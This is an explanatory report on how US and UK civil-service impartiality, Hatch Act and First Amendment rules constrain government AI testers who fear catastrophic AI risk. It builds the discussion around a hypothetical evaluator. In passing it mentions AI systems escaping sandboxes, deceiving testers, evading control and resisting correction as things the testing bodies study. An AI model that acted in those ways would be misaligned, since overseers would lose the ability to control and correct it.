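# Civil-service impartiality and officials with strong views on AI risk

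## What impartiality means for officials who work on AI

Civil-service impartiality is the duty of government officials to serve elected governments of any party equally well and to keep their own politics out of official work. It applies to tax inspectors and border guards, and in the last few years it has also applied to a small group of scientists who test advanced AI for the British and American governments. Some people who do this work believe the systems they test could one day cause a catastrophe. The leaders they serve may disagree, and may want the technology built faster.

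### Career officials and political appointees

The duty of impartiality applies to career officials, who get their jobs on merit and keep them when the governing party changes. Elected leaders themselves choose political appointees, who work alongside career officials and normally leave when the leaders do.

*The Civil Service* (Torrance, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, describes the British rules. About 550,000 people work in the Home Civil Service, and the law requires selection "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition", except for special advisers, the political aides whom ministers bring in. The US government has a separate job category, Schedule C, for political appointees with policy or confidential duties.

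Neither country started out this way. British officials once got their posts through patronage, the favour of someone powerful. In 1853 William Gladstone, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, asked Charles Trevelyan, the senior official at the Treasury, and Sir Stafford Northcote to review the system. Their report of February 1854 recommended competitive examinations, promotion on merit and a permanent, politically neutral service. One model was the East India Company, a private firm that had trained its administrators at its own college since 1806. A commission to oversee open recruitment began work in 1855, but ministers did not carry out the main proposals until 1870. Torrance quotes the historian Lord Hennessy, who described the result as a service "able to transfer its loyalty and expertise from one elected government to the next".

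In the United States, winning parties rewarded their supporters with most executive-branch jobs. The practice came under strain as the federal civilian workforce grew from 51,000 in 1871 to 100,000 in 1881. The Pendleton Act of 1883 required applicants for the jobs it covered to take competitive exams, and barred superiors from firing those employees for refusing to do political work.

These American details come from the Office of Personnel Management's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), which uses the history to justify a new rule. The rule creates Schedule Policy/Career, a category of career officials in policy roles whom agencies can dismiss without the usual appeal. The office therefore has an interest in emphasizing how little job security the reformers of 1883 provided, and it does emphasize this. The record supports this point,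 since Congress did not require written reasons for a dismissal until 1912, and employees had no right of appeal until the 1940s, when veterans got one.

Both reforms aimed to stop party leaders from handing out public jobs. A scientist who fears AI poses a different problem. Her fear does not make her a member of any party, and she will probably pass a competitive examination if she knows the subject well.

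### Four meanings of one word

People use "impartiality" for at least four different demands. Britain's official rules include them all, though not all under that name. The Civil Service Code, which ministers publish under a 2010 Act, lists four core values: integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality.

In its narrowest sense, impartiality means serving governments of different political persuasions equally well, as the Code requires of officials. *Nate Burnikell*, an official biography, provides an example. Burnikell worked on the Covid response and on a scheme to house Ukrainian refugees, then ran safety work in the taskforce that became Britain's AI testing body, all under Conservative governments. He is now a senior leader of that body under a Labour prime minister.

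Officials are also expected to be impartial towards the policy of the day, which means helping to carry out a lawful decision whatever they think of it. Sir Robert Armstrong, then head of the civil service, gave the classic British statement of this principle in a 1985 memorandum. He wrote that the service has no constitutional personality or responsibility separate from the elected government. Its job is to advise ministers while they form a policy and then to help them carry it out. An AI tester might work just as hard for a Democratic president as for a Republican one, but quietly keep her team on scenarios in which AI escapes human control after her leaders tell staff to concentrate on cyberattacks and chemical weapons. If she would do this under either party, she is impartial between parties but not towards policy.

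The Code uses the term "objectivity" for impartiality towards evidence, which means basing advice and decisions on rigorous analysis. An official can fail to be objective by being too eager to please. Suppose a minister wants good news for the launch of a partnership with an AI company, and the official in charge of the summary trims the finding that the company's model gave useful help with a dangerous pathogen. The official hasn't resisted the government's policy, but he has given the minister a false picture of the model.

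The Code covers freedom from private interest under integrity, which requires officials to put the obligations of public service above their personal interests. A tester who owns shares in the company whose model she is testing may run careful experiments that other laboratories replicate. Her evidence is sound, but she still has a conflict of interest, because the public has no good way of knowing whether her next result will be as honest.

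An official can also take one party's side without gaining personally. For example, an official with no shares or outside ties might pass early findings on AI and jobs to one party's candidates before an election.

Evidence that answers one charge of bias may not answer another. If critics doubt that an AI tester will carry out a policy she considers reckless, showing that she has never given money to a politician does not address their doubt. Similarly, her loyal service under three presidents is little evidence that her measurements are right.

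### Catastrophic AI risk and the people who study it

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, loss of human control or comparable harm. People could cause such harm by misusing AI, for instance if a terrorist used an AI system to help make a biological weapon. AI systems could also cause it themselves if they become capable enough to pursue aims that nobody intended and to resist correction. Researchers disagree widely about how likely any of this is.

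Governments now pay officials to study the risks of AI. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems, researches whether they can copy themselves, manipulate people and evade attempts to control them, among other topics. As early as January 2024, the British government was advertising for a "Loss of Control Evaluations Lead" on WiredGov, a site for government notices. Whoever took that job would have to think about AI escaping human control as part of their official duties.

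The official reason for hiring people with strong views on AI risk is their expertise. Governments cannot judge a technology that only its makers understand, and the AI Security Institute's careers page argues that responsible action requires technical knowledge "in the heart of government". Most people with that knowledge acquired it elsewhere. The institute's more than 100 technical staff come from companies, universities and nonprofit laboratories. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced the appointment of Leung, who once led the governance team at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

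Some of the relevant expertise is also found in the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, organisations and funders whose main concern is preventing catastrophic AI risk. People who have spent years working out how to catch a model deceiving its testers often did so because they were worried about such deception. A government that refused to hire anyone with that worry would probably have fewer good testers to choose from.

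The AI Security Institute's job adverts ask for both conviction and restraint. *Expression of Interest*, an advert for technical staff, tells applicants that "governments are critical for advanced AI going well" and offers specialists an allowance that can roughly double their basic civil-service salary. It also refers applicants to the Civil Service Code. *Director AISI*, a June 2026 advert for the institute's top job, called for someone comfortable "holding difficult positions with senior stakeholders where evidence demands it". The successful candidate would also advise ministers and come under the Code.

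### The two testing bodies

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It grew out of a government taskforce, and ministers launched it as the AI Safety Institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The government renamed it in February 2025. techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) says the government also strengthened its focus on security risks. Its staff test leading AI systems before and after companies release them, publish research, and brief ministers and allied governments. It has about 200 employees and £66 million a year in funding. It relies on the cooperation of the companies whose models it tests, and *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes its position as delicate as calls for regulation grow louder.

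Its American counterpart (the US centre) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure.

The US centre has had three names. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The department justified the change by complaining that others had used security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, as quoted in CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton,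 *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Within two weeks news agencies were calling the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's current duties. Staff make voluntary testing agreements with AI companies and lead unclassified tests of AI abilities that could threaten national security. They are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". They also assess foreign systems for hidden malicious behaviour and represent the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of its technology.

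An evaluator who joined at the start to work on AI safety under Biden could have kept her job through all of this while her employer's policy changed. Armstrong wrote his doctrine for that situation, though for British civil servants.

According to the Associated Press, the centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring how much AI adds to what a person could do unaided, but this guidance doesn't replace the missing test results. The centre has no permanent director, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

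### Five acts

A hypothetical model evaluator at one of these bodies is a career official, hired for her technical skill. On a normal day she might test whether a new model will guide a novice through making a toxin, or whether it will try to escape the sealed computer environment in which she runs it. After much reading, she has come to believe that AI could kill everyone. She is considering five actions.

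1. She posts under her own name that AI could kill everyone and that governments should slow it down.
2. She gives money to a political committee that backs candidates for their positions on AI regulation, or raises money for it.
3. She advises her leaders in writing against a policy they favour.
4. She releases a test result that her leaders have withheld.
5. She delays carrying out an instruction that she thinks is dangerous.

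The post is issue advocacy because she argues about a policy without supporting a party or candidate. She writes it at home, on her own account. Even so, her leaders may wonder whether she will work wholeheartedly on a policy of building faster, and a company whose model fails her next test will bring up the post.

The donation takes her into electoral politics. She may care only about AI and choose candidates from both parties, but the committee exists to help some politicians defeat others. In the United States, the Hatch Act, the main law on federal employees' political activity, applies here.

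Written advice seems the least contentious of the five, since Armstrong counted advising ministers among the service's basic tasks. It can also be made public. In late November 2026 two leaders of UK AISI wrote to the prime minister, and both the institute and the prime minister's office published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The evaluator's leaders would find her memo harder to welcome, because she would be telling them that they are wrong.

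An official who releases a withheld result takes that decision away from the people responsible for it. They may have withheld the result for a bad reason, such as embarrassment, or for a good one, such as a security flaw that the company has not yet fixed. The official may not know which. The US centre is publishing fewer and fewer reports, so an official there could plausibly face this choice.

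Delay is harder to see from outside than refusing or leaking, because the official does the paperwork but takes, say, three weeks longer over it. She might call this buying time for her leaders to reconsider. When the Office of Personnel Management wrote its 2026 rule, it had in mind officials who obstruct by "intentionally subverting Presidential directives", and her leaders might well see her as one of them.

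Small details of the story could matter a great deal, including how senior she is, whether she raised the danger with her superiors first, and how strong her evidence is. It would also matter whether she is right about AI, but nobody can settle that when she has to act. She has duties to elected leaders, to the evidence from her tests, and to a public that may be in danger. Which of the five acts may she do when she cannot fulfil all three duties?

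## What US law lets federal employees say and do

The evaluator may publish her post from home and make her donation in her own time if she keeps her job title out of both. She may not raise money for the political committee at any time. These rules come mostly from the Hatch Act, which Congress passed in 1939 to keep party politics out of federal administration. Separate rules limit her paid writing and her lobbying at work, and the First Amendment limits how far her employer can punish her for speech.

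### How the Hatch Act works

Congress rewrote the Hatch Act in 1993. Its opening section in the U.S. Code, *Political participation*, sets a policy of encouraging federal employees to take part in politics "fully, freely, and without fear of penalty or reprisal", except where a law expressly forbids it.

Most of the exceptions depend on the term "political activity". The regulations in the eCFR's *Political Activities of Federal Employees* define it as activity "directed toward the success or failure of" a party, a candidate for partisan office or a partisan political group. An office is partisan if any candidate for it runs as the nominee of a party that won votes in the last presidential election. Congressional races therefore count, including primaries. A partisan political group can be an organisation that has ties to a party or candidate, has a partisan purpose, or engages in partisan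 political activity.

Some bans apply only at work. An employee may not engage in political activity while on duty, inside a federal building, wearing official insignia or using a government vehicle. The evaluator may legally give $50 to a candidate from home on a Saturday, but she breaks the law if she makes the same payment on her phone at her desk at work.

Other bans follow her home. Under section 7323 of the U.S. Code, she may never:

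- use her official authority to affect an election, which includes using her title in political activity;
- ask for, accept or receive political contributions, apart from a narrow exception for union committees;
- run for partisan office;
- encourage or discourage political activity by people who have certain business before her office, such as an application for a contract or licence.

The ban on approaching people who have business before the office could matter at the US centre because it covers employees of a company that has applied for a contract there. The centre's voluntary testing agreements do not appear on the statute's list. An evaluator who wanted to recruit a developer's engineer to a campaign would be wise to ask a lawyer first.

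### Who may campaign

Under the Hatch Act, most federal employees are "less restricted" and may campaign for candidates in their own time. "Further restricted" employees may not take an active part in campaigns or in running a political party, even while on leave. The Office of Special Counsel, which investigates violations of the Act, lists the further restricted agencies and jobs in *Federal Employee Hatch Act Information*.

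A scientist at the Commerce Department is less restricted, because the department is not on the list. Someone who tests AI models for the National Security Agency or the CIA is further restricted, however junior. Career members of the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of permanent managers, are further restricted in every agency. An evaluator who organises for a candidate at weekends would therefore have to stop if she were promoted to a career executive post, even at the same centre.

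Further restricted employees may still endorse a candidate in public if they do not act "in concert with" a party, a campaign or a partisan group. In one example from the regulations, an employee may print a thousand fliers at her own expense and hand them out at a shopping mall, but she may not hand out fliers that the candidate's campaign printed.

The table below assumes that the employee is off duty, outside federal buildings and not using an official title.

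| Act | Commerce scientist | Career senior executive or intelligence-agency tester |
|---|---|---|
| Argues that governments should slow AI down | Yes | Yes |
| Endorses a candidate on a personal account | Yes | Yes, if acting alone |
| Gives money to a candidate or political committee | Yes | Yes |
| Shares a political committee's post | Yes, unless it asks for money | No |
| Volunteers for a candidate's campaign | Yes | No |
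| Serves as an officer of a political committee | Yes, without soliciting or accepting money | No |
| Hosts a fundraiser | No | No |
| Runs for Congress | No | No |

Agencies may not add political restrictions of their own for ordinary career staff. For example, the Commerce Department could not ban its AI testers from all campaign activity on the grounds that their work is sensitive. The Hatch Act binds "special government employees" only while they are doing government work. This category of temporary staff could include a professor who advises the centre for a few weeks a year.

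### When an argument about AI becomes political activity

The Act usually doesn't restrict arguing for a policy, even at work. According to the Office of Special Counsel's *Hatch Act FAQs*, employees may give their opinions on matters such as gun control, abortion and immigration while on duty. The evaluator could therefore tell colleagues over lunch that Congress should slow AI down. She would probably keep this freedom even if AI came to divide the parties as sharply as abortion does.

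Whether a statement counts as political activity can depend on the setting. Investigators consider what the employee said and when, the audience and its size, the working relationship between the people involved, the medium, the wider context, and whether anyone mentioned a candidate or party. An employee can break the rules without naming a candidate.

The office illustrates this with a candidate's proposal to abolish a federal agency. Staff who talk over lunch about the harm it would do, without naming the candidate, are not engaging in political activity. If one of them emails ten colleagues an editorial criticizing the proposal several months before the election, adding that "we should do everything we can to stop it", the office would need to investigate further. If she shares the editorial on social media the day before the election, tags fifty coworkers and adds that it is something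 to think about tomorrow, she has engaged in political activity. A tribunal might judge a close case differently from the office.

A similar case could arise over AI. In June 2026 Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, lost a Democratic primary for Congress, as Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Suppose that on the eve of that primary, an evaluator had shared an old article about the RAISE Act that named Bores, and had tagged dozens of coworkers who lived in the district. The office would probably have called this political activity, even if she wrote nothing about voting for him.

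During President Trump's first term, the office treated the slogan "#resist" as opposition to a president who was already running for re-election. But guidance reproduced by FEDweek, a news service for federal employees, allowed "#ResistKavanaugh", which was about a Supreme Court nominee. By the same logic, an evaluator could probably put a "pause AI" sticker on her office door, but would have to take it down if a candidate for Congress adopted the phrase as a campaign slogan and she meant the sticker as support.

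Federal employees may lawfully engage in some political activity. A less restricted evaluator could lawfully have shared the RAISE Act article from home in the evening, provided that she did not use her title, ask for money or aim the post at people she supervised. Sharing it from her desk at work would have broken the law. The test for issue advocacy therefore matters most at work. It also matters at home if she is further restricted, because she may not act together with a campaign even when off duty.

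### Enforcement since 2024

The Office of Special Counsel takes its cases to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal for federal employment disputes. The proceedings are administrative, not criminal. Under section 7326 of the U.S. Code, penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal and a ban of up to five years from federal jobs. The board can also impose a civil fine of up to $1,000, before adjustment for inflation.

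The Office of Special Counsel has changed its approach to enforcing the Hatch Act twice since 2024. In May of that year its head, Hampton Dellinger, announced that he would take cases against White House staff to the Merit Systems Protection Board instead of referring them to the president. He would also pursue people who had already left government and ban candidates' campaign items from federal workplaces year-round. In *Special Counsel Dellinger Announces Updates to OSC’s Hatch Act Enforcement*, the office also said that talk about policy could count as political activity close to an election, but that an employee who used a campaign's phrase in a real policy discussion had not necessarily done anything wrong.

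President Trump fired Dellinger early in 2025. On 25 April, the Office of Special Counsel, under an acting head, withdrew the guidance through its *Hatch Act Advisory Opinion Rescinding Advisory Opinions* (2025). The office concluded that the year-round ban on campaign items burdened free speech too heavily and that the statement about policy talk had caused confusion. The older ban on political activity at work remained in force, as did the office's general advice on discussing policy.

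Now that the 2026 midterms are over, the change lets the evaluator bring a Bores campaign mug to work, unless Bores becomes a candidate again. But she may not display a sticker from a political committee that supported him, because the committee still exists and the office treats support for partisan groups as political activity all year.

The office also went back to sending cases against the White House's commissioned officers, its senior aides, to the president. CREW, an ethics watchdog, criticised this decision in *Under temporary leadership, OSC reverses progress on Hatch Act*, arguing that presidents of both parties have almost never done more than counsel the aides concerned, while junior civil servants have faced discipline for lesser violations. The office says the board may lack authority over such aides. If an AI tester and a White House aide made the same partisan remark at work,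 the tester's case could now go to the board, while the aide's would go to the president.

The Office of Special Counsel is returning to one part of the 2024 approach, bringing Hatch Act cases against former employees. It had paused new cases in April 2025 while it waited for a ruling on the board's power to hear them. A judge at the board confirmed that power, and the office's *OSC Issues New Hatch Act Advisory Opinion Clarifying Jurisdiction* announced in December 2025 that the cases would resume. Resigning doesn't erase a violation, which matters in a field where people move between government, companies and nonprofits. A hearing officer fined one former Veterans Affairs employee $1,000 and barred them from federal employment for five years for running for partisan office while still in the job, according to FEDweek's *On Hatch Act, Wide Range of Barred Behaviors and Resulting Penalties*.

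Three settlements described in the Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Highlights Recent Hatch Act Enforcement Actions* (February 2026) illustrate how the Hatch Act is enforced. One employee pressed a patient about her choice of candidate during a mental health assessment on Election Day. The patient wondered whether this was part of the test and later had to retake it. The employee accepted a 21-day unpaid suspension. Another employee sent political messages while on duty on at least 31 days, as many as ten a day, and accepted a 30-day unpaid suspension. A supervisor who ran for partisan office and asked for contributions accepted ten days.

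All three cases involved candidates, not just arguments about policy. The office chose which cases to publicize, so these examples can't show that it never pursues employees for talking about policy. But they fit its written advice and suggest that an evaluator who posts about AI faces less risk under the Hatch Act than one who keeps messaging colleagues about an election.

### The AI political committees

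The evaluator would have had several groups to choose from when donating in 2026. Stan put spending by AI-focused super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Of the two dominant networks, Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future's donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First has backing from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

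The Leading the Future and Public First networks each have a committee for each party. *Networks*, part of a spending tracker by the writer Molly White at Citation Needed, lists Think Big as Leading the Future's Democratic arm and American Mission as its Republican arm. In the Public First network, Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats and Defending Our Values supports Republicans.

Under the Hatch Act, a committee that supports both parties can still be partisan. A partisan political group is any organisation that is formed to support a party's candidates or that engages in partisan political activity. All these super PACs fit the definition, so the evaluator must make her donation off duty and away from the office, even if she splits it evenly between Democrats and Republicans.

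The networks' nonprofit arms are harder to classify. Both are 501(c)(4) organisations, "social welfare" groups that can combine issue campaigns with some election work and don't have to disclose their donors. The Office of Special Counsel decides case by case whether such a group is partisan. Investigators look at the group's stated purpose, its spending, its filings with the government, how prominently it advertises its political activity, and whether it shares staff, offices or a website with a political committee.

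Public First Action, the nonprofit in the network that favours regulation, would probably count as partisan. It shares most of its name with a super PAC. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in a single quarter, and an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu credits it with backing candidates in 11 races. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) provides some contrary evidence, noting that Anthropic gave money to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that none of it went to elections. But a condition on one gift shows little about how the group spends the rest of its money, and investigators would look at the whole organisation.

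Build American AI, a nonprofit aligned with Leading the Future, is harder to classify as partisan or nonpartisan. Citation Needed describes its work as issue campaigns and organising against stricter regulation, which suggests it isn't partisan. But it received $5 million from Leading the Future, according to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet. Knowing whether the two organisations share staff and offices might settle the question.

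The evaluator may give money to any of these groups. If the group is partisan, she may not ask anyone else to give, even a friend at home, and she may not forward an invitation to its fundraising dinner or "like" its appeal for money. A less restricted employee may help organise the dinner by choosing the menu and stuffing envelopes, as long as she does not host it or collect contributions. If the group works only on issues, the Hatch Act does not bar the evaluator from asking for money, but government ethics rules would still forbid her to ask her subordinates or the companies whose models she tests.

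Her own donation would be lawful but not necessarily private. Super PACs' public filings must name donors who give more than $200 in a year. Axios reported that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had given more than $2 million in total to the Public First super PAC, so if she gave to it, her name could appear beside those of people whose products she evaluates. That might raise conflict-of-interest questions, but the Hatch Act does not forbid it.

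### Job titles, paid writing and lobbying

The general ethics rules for federal employees apply even when the evaluator's post has nothing to do with an election. She may not use her title in a way that suggests the government agrees with her. In an essay, she may mention her job as one of several biographical details, as long as she gives it no special prominence. In a scientific journal, she may use her title with a clear disclaimer. If the essay endorses a candidate, the stricter Hatch Act rule applies and she must leave her title out.

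The Office of Special Counsel allows a federal employee to list her job in her social media profile and post about politics from the same account, provided that she does not mention the job in her political posts. An evaluator who begins a post "As a government AI tester, I'm voting for..." breaks this rule, even when she is off duty.

A federal employee may not accept outside payment for writing or speaking that relates to her official duties. That includes work that deals in significant part with her current assignments, those of the past year, or her agency's current programmes. A magazine could pay the evaluator for an essay on the history of neural networks, since she may draw on general expertise in her field, but it couldn't pay her for an article on how the centre tests models for dangerous biological knowledge. She could write that article unpaid if she used no nonpublic information.

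The Anti-Lobbying Act of 1919 bars officials from spending appropriated funds, including paid working time, on trying to influence legislation unless Congress authorises it. The Justice Department has long read the law as aimed mainly at large campaigns urging the public to pressure legislators. Officials may still answer questions from members of Congress and send requests for legislation through official channels. The evaluator could write to her senator at the weekend in favour of a licensing law for AI, but she could not spend a week at work using the centre's mailing list to get others to write.

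### What the First Amendment protects

A post can comply with all of these rules and still anger the evaluator's leaders. Whether they may discipline her for it depends largely on how the Supreme Court has applied the First Amendment to public employees.

Courts ask whether an employee spoke as a citizen or as part of their job. The leading case is *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006). Richard Ceballos, a Los Angeles prosecutor, wrote a memo recommending that his office drop a case because he believed the police had misrepresented facts to get a search warrant. He claimed that his superiors retaliated against him. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the First Amendment does not protect statements that public employees make as part of their official duties.

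The evaluator's post would normally pass this test, because posting her opinions on a personal account is not part of her job. The post might fail if she ran the centre's public communications. Her written advice against her leaders' policy would fail, because advising them is part of her job. She has more constitutional protection when she criticises AI policy in public than when she raises the same concern privately with her boss. Whistleblower law may still protect some internal warnings.

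If she spoke as a citizen on a matter of public concern, courts weigh her interest in speaking against her employer's interest in running public services efficiently. The test comes from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). An Illinois school board dismissed Marvin Pickering, a teacher, for writing to a local newspaper to criticise how it had raised and spent money. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour. His letter had not disrupted the schools or targeted anyone he worked with every day.

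Catastrophic AI risk is plainly a matter of public concern, so the argument would be about disruption. If a company withdrew from the US centre's voluntary testing and blamed an official's post, her leaders would have evidence of harm. Courts also let an employer act before harm occurs if it can reasonably predict that harm. The leaders would have a stronger case if she led the testing team or attacked a particular company while evaluating its model. A junior engineer who wrote in general terms that AI could kill everyone would be in a better position. In many cases in between, a court could reasonably rule for either side, so an official can't know the result before she posts.

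The government faces a harder test when it bans speech in advance than when it punishes one employee afterwards. In *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995), the Court considered a law that barred federal employees from accepting fees for speeches and articles, even when the subject had nothing to do with their work. It affected a postal worker who lectured on the Quaker religion and a government microbiologist who reviewed dance performances, among others. The Court ruled for the employees. To justify such a ban, the government must show that the speech's "necessary impact on the actual operation" of government outweighs the interests of the employees and their potential audiences.

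A rule forbidding all staff at the US centre to discuss catastrophic AI risk in public would therefore be harder to defend than a reprimand for one damaging post. The centre's lawyers could answer that an AI tester's opinions about AI bear directly on her job, unlike a microbiologist's dance reviews. That would help them, but they would still need to show why a complete ban was necessary.

Partisan activity gets less protection. In *Civil Service Commission v. National Association of Letter Carriers* (1973), the Court upheld the older, stricter Hatch Act, which barred most federal employees from active campaigning. It applied the *Pickering* balance and accepted that Congress could limit partisan work to ensure fair administration and protect employees from pressure to campaign for their bosses. It also accepted that Congress could limit such work simply because it might make officials look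 biased and so weaken public confidence in their impartiality.

Most federal employees are therefore free to campaign largely because Congress chose to allow it in 1993. If Congress decided that people who test AI models should look as neutral as FBI employees, it could probably add them to the further restricted list without violating the Constitution. Under that group's current rules, the evaluator could still post her warning and send her donation, but she could no longer knock on doors for a candidate.

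## What UK rules let civil servants and government scientists say and do

If the evaluator worked for UK AISI, her online post would probably get her into more trouble than her donation. Like the Hatch Act, British rules cover party politics, but they also restrict what officials say in public about politically controversial policies. They are strictest about policies that the official's own minister is responsible for.

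### The Civil Service Code

Section 7 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 sets minimum requirements for the civil service's code of conduct. The code must require officials to work for the government of the day "whatever its political complexion" and to uphold the four core values. Ministers write the rest and lay it before Parliament, so a government could tighten or loosen most of the rules on speech without a new law.

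The version in force is the UK government's *The Civil Service code* (2015). It is part of each official's contract, and someone who breaks it risks discipline or dismissal. Its four values would affect the evaluator in different ways:

- Integrity means that she may not disclose official information without authority, even after she leaves, and that she needs a minister's authorisation for contact with the media.
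- Honesty means that she may not knowingly mislead ministers or Parliament.
- Objectivity means that she may not ignore inconvenient facts when she gives advice. She also may not frustrate a policy by failing to act on it once ministers have decided.
- Impartiality means that her personal political views may not determine her advice. She must keep the confidence of today's ministers in a way that would let her earn the same confidence from a future government.

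The duty to a future government limits praise as well as criticism. *Political Impartiality*, an unofficial guide for civil servants, advises them to explain ministers' decisions in public without defending them, because an official who praises a policy this year may have to help reverse it next year. An evaluator who thinks the government is right about AI should therefore keep that view to herself.

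Ministers last amended the Code in March 2015. Dame Antonia Romeo, the head of the civil service, intends to "refresh" it, according to Torrance.

### Whether the Code binds UK AISI's staff

UK AISI has hired some of its staff without the open competition that the 2010 Act normally requires. In 2024 it told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, that the specialists it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. Section 12 of the Act allows the Commission to make exceptions to open competition when the needs of the civil service justify them. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how it tried out a new form of exception, the "class approval", with the institute.

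A class approval, given before a department knows whom it will appoint, lets it make several appointments under set conditions, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025). UK AISI's conditions specified the type of role and required technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the results, raised the department's allowance and then offered the approach to other organisations.

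Exceptions are fairly rare for so large a service. The Civil Service Commission considered 442 between January and November 2025, about two-fifths of them for senior posts, according to its *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends* (2025). Someone appointed by exception can normally stay for only two years, unless the Commission agrees to an extension.

These exceptions change how the institute selects people, but the Code still binds those it selects. Under the Act, the Code may excuse only special advisers from objectivity and impartiality. The institute also recruits by the ordinary route. In *Research Scientist*, an advert for a post in "strategic awareness", the AI Security Institute cites the Code and promises fair and open competition. In another advert, also titled *Research Scientist*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology offers a salary of £85,000 and a civil service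 pension.

The UK government's *General election guidance 2024* also applies the rules on political activity to people seconded into the civil service, for as long as the secondment lasts. An engineer seconded from an AI company for six months could not continue a public campaign about AI policy during that time, even if the company still employed him.

A critic could still object to the fast route because open competition exists to stop insiders from choosing their friends, and recruiters who hire within a week from a small field may well choose people they already know. The Commission's interview conditions offer some protection against incompetent appointments, but less against a team whose members all have the same view of AI.

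### Who may take part in politics

The detailed rules are in section 4.4 of the UK government's *Civil Service Management Code* (2015), which divides officials into three groups.

| Group | Members | National political activity | Local political activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politically free | Industrial and non-office grades | Allowed | Allowed |
| Intermediate | Everyone not in the other two groups | With permission | With permission |
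| Politically restricted | Senior Civil Service, Grades 6 and 7, Fast Stream trainees | Banned | With permission |

Even the politically free may not take part in politics on duty, in uniform or on official premises.

"National political activity" includes standing for Parliament, canvassing for a party and holding office in one. It also includes "speaking in public on matters of national political controversy" and expressing views on such matters in letters to the press, books, articles or leaflets. A British official at Grade 7 who published a book demanding a halt to AI development might therefore be breaking a flat ban, even if the book left out parties and candidates. The Hatch Act would allow an American evaluator to publish the same book.

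The list does not mention social media, but officials' posts there are unlikely to be exempt. *May 2026 Elections* (2026), the UK government's latest pre-election guidance, requires officials to avoid anything that could call their impartiality into question, and applies this duty to online communication "in the same way as other activity".

Much therefore depends on the evaluator's grade. Grades 6 and 7 are the two levels just below the Senior Civil Service, and many experienced specialists hold them. Salary is a poor guide to grade at UK AISI because technical staff there receive large allowances.

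If she is in the intermediate group, she can ask for permission. Departments should normally refuse only when the post is "sensitive". A post is sensitive if, for example, its holder is closely involved in advising ministers, works in an area subject to national security, or regularly speaks for the department in dealings with companies. A tester who negotiates access to an unreleased model and then briefs a minister on the results could meet all three descriptions. The "strategic awareness" post also requires security clearance. Her department would therefore have good grounds to refuse, though it would have to explain its decision and tell her about her right of appeal.

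### Whether AI risk is a matter of political controversy

The Management Code does not define "national political controversy". The phrase could cover only questions that divide the parties or, more broadly, any policy that politicians are arguing about.

The broader reading better fits how careful officials behave. *Political Impartiality* advises Department for Transport staff not to sign petitions against HS2, a high-speed railway. The leaders of both main parties supported HS2 for most of its history, and the fiercest arguments over it were within the parties, but a transport official who signed would still have embarrassed her minister.

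The warning in the evaluator's post and its demand that governments slow AI down may deserve different answers. The government itself pays staff at UK AISI to study how people might lose control of AI, so an official who says the danger exists is not obviously contradicting ministers. Saying that catastrophe is likely goes further than the government does, but it is still a claim about the technology. The demand to slow down is directed at ministers, and meeting it would be expensive for companies they want to attract. On the broader reading, this demand is probably already controversial. The claim about danger could become controversial too, for example if a party leader dismissed it as scaremongering.

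For UK AISI's own staff, another rule may make the question less important. Officials outside the politically free group must "avoid comment altogether about matters of controversy affecting the responsibility of their own Ministers". The rule applies even if the controversy is neither national nor party-political. The evaluator works for the department responsible for AI, so a dispute about AI policy is enough to bar her from commenting on it. An official of the same grade at the tax authority could reasonably argue that AI is not her ministers' responsibility, which would leave her freer to warn the public about AI than the evaluator who tests it.

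This is a real drawback, though there is a reason for it. Few people will take a tax official's call for a pause in AI development as a sign of what the government's experts privately believe. But if a UK AISI tester calls for one, journalists will report that the government's own scientists disagree with its policy, and companies may wonder whether their next test will be fair.

### Speaking at events and to journalists

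Section 4.2 of the Management Code applies when officials speak as part of their jobs. They must get clearance before any publication, broadcast or public talk that draws on official information or experience. Ministers must authorise contact with the media, but they can do this for whole groups of jobs.

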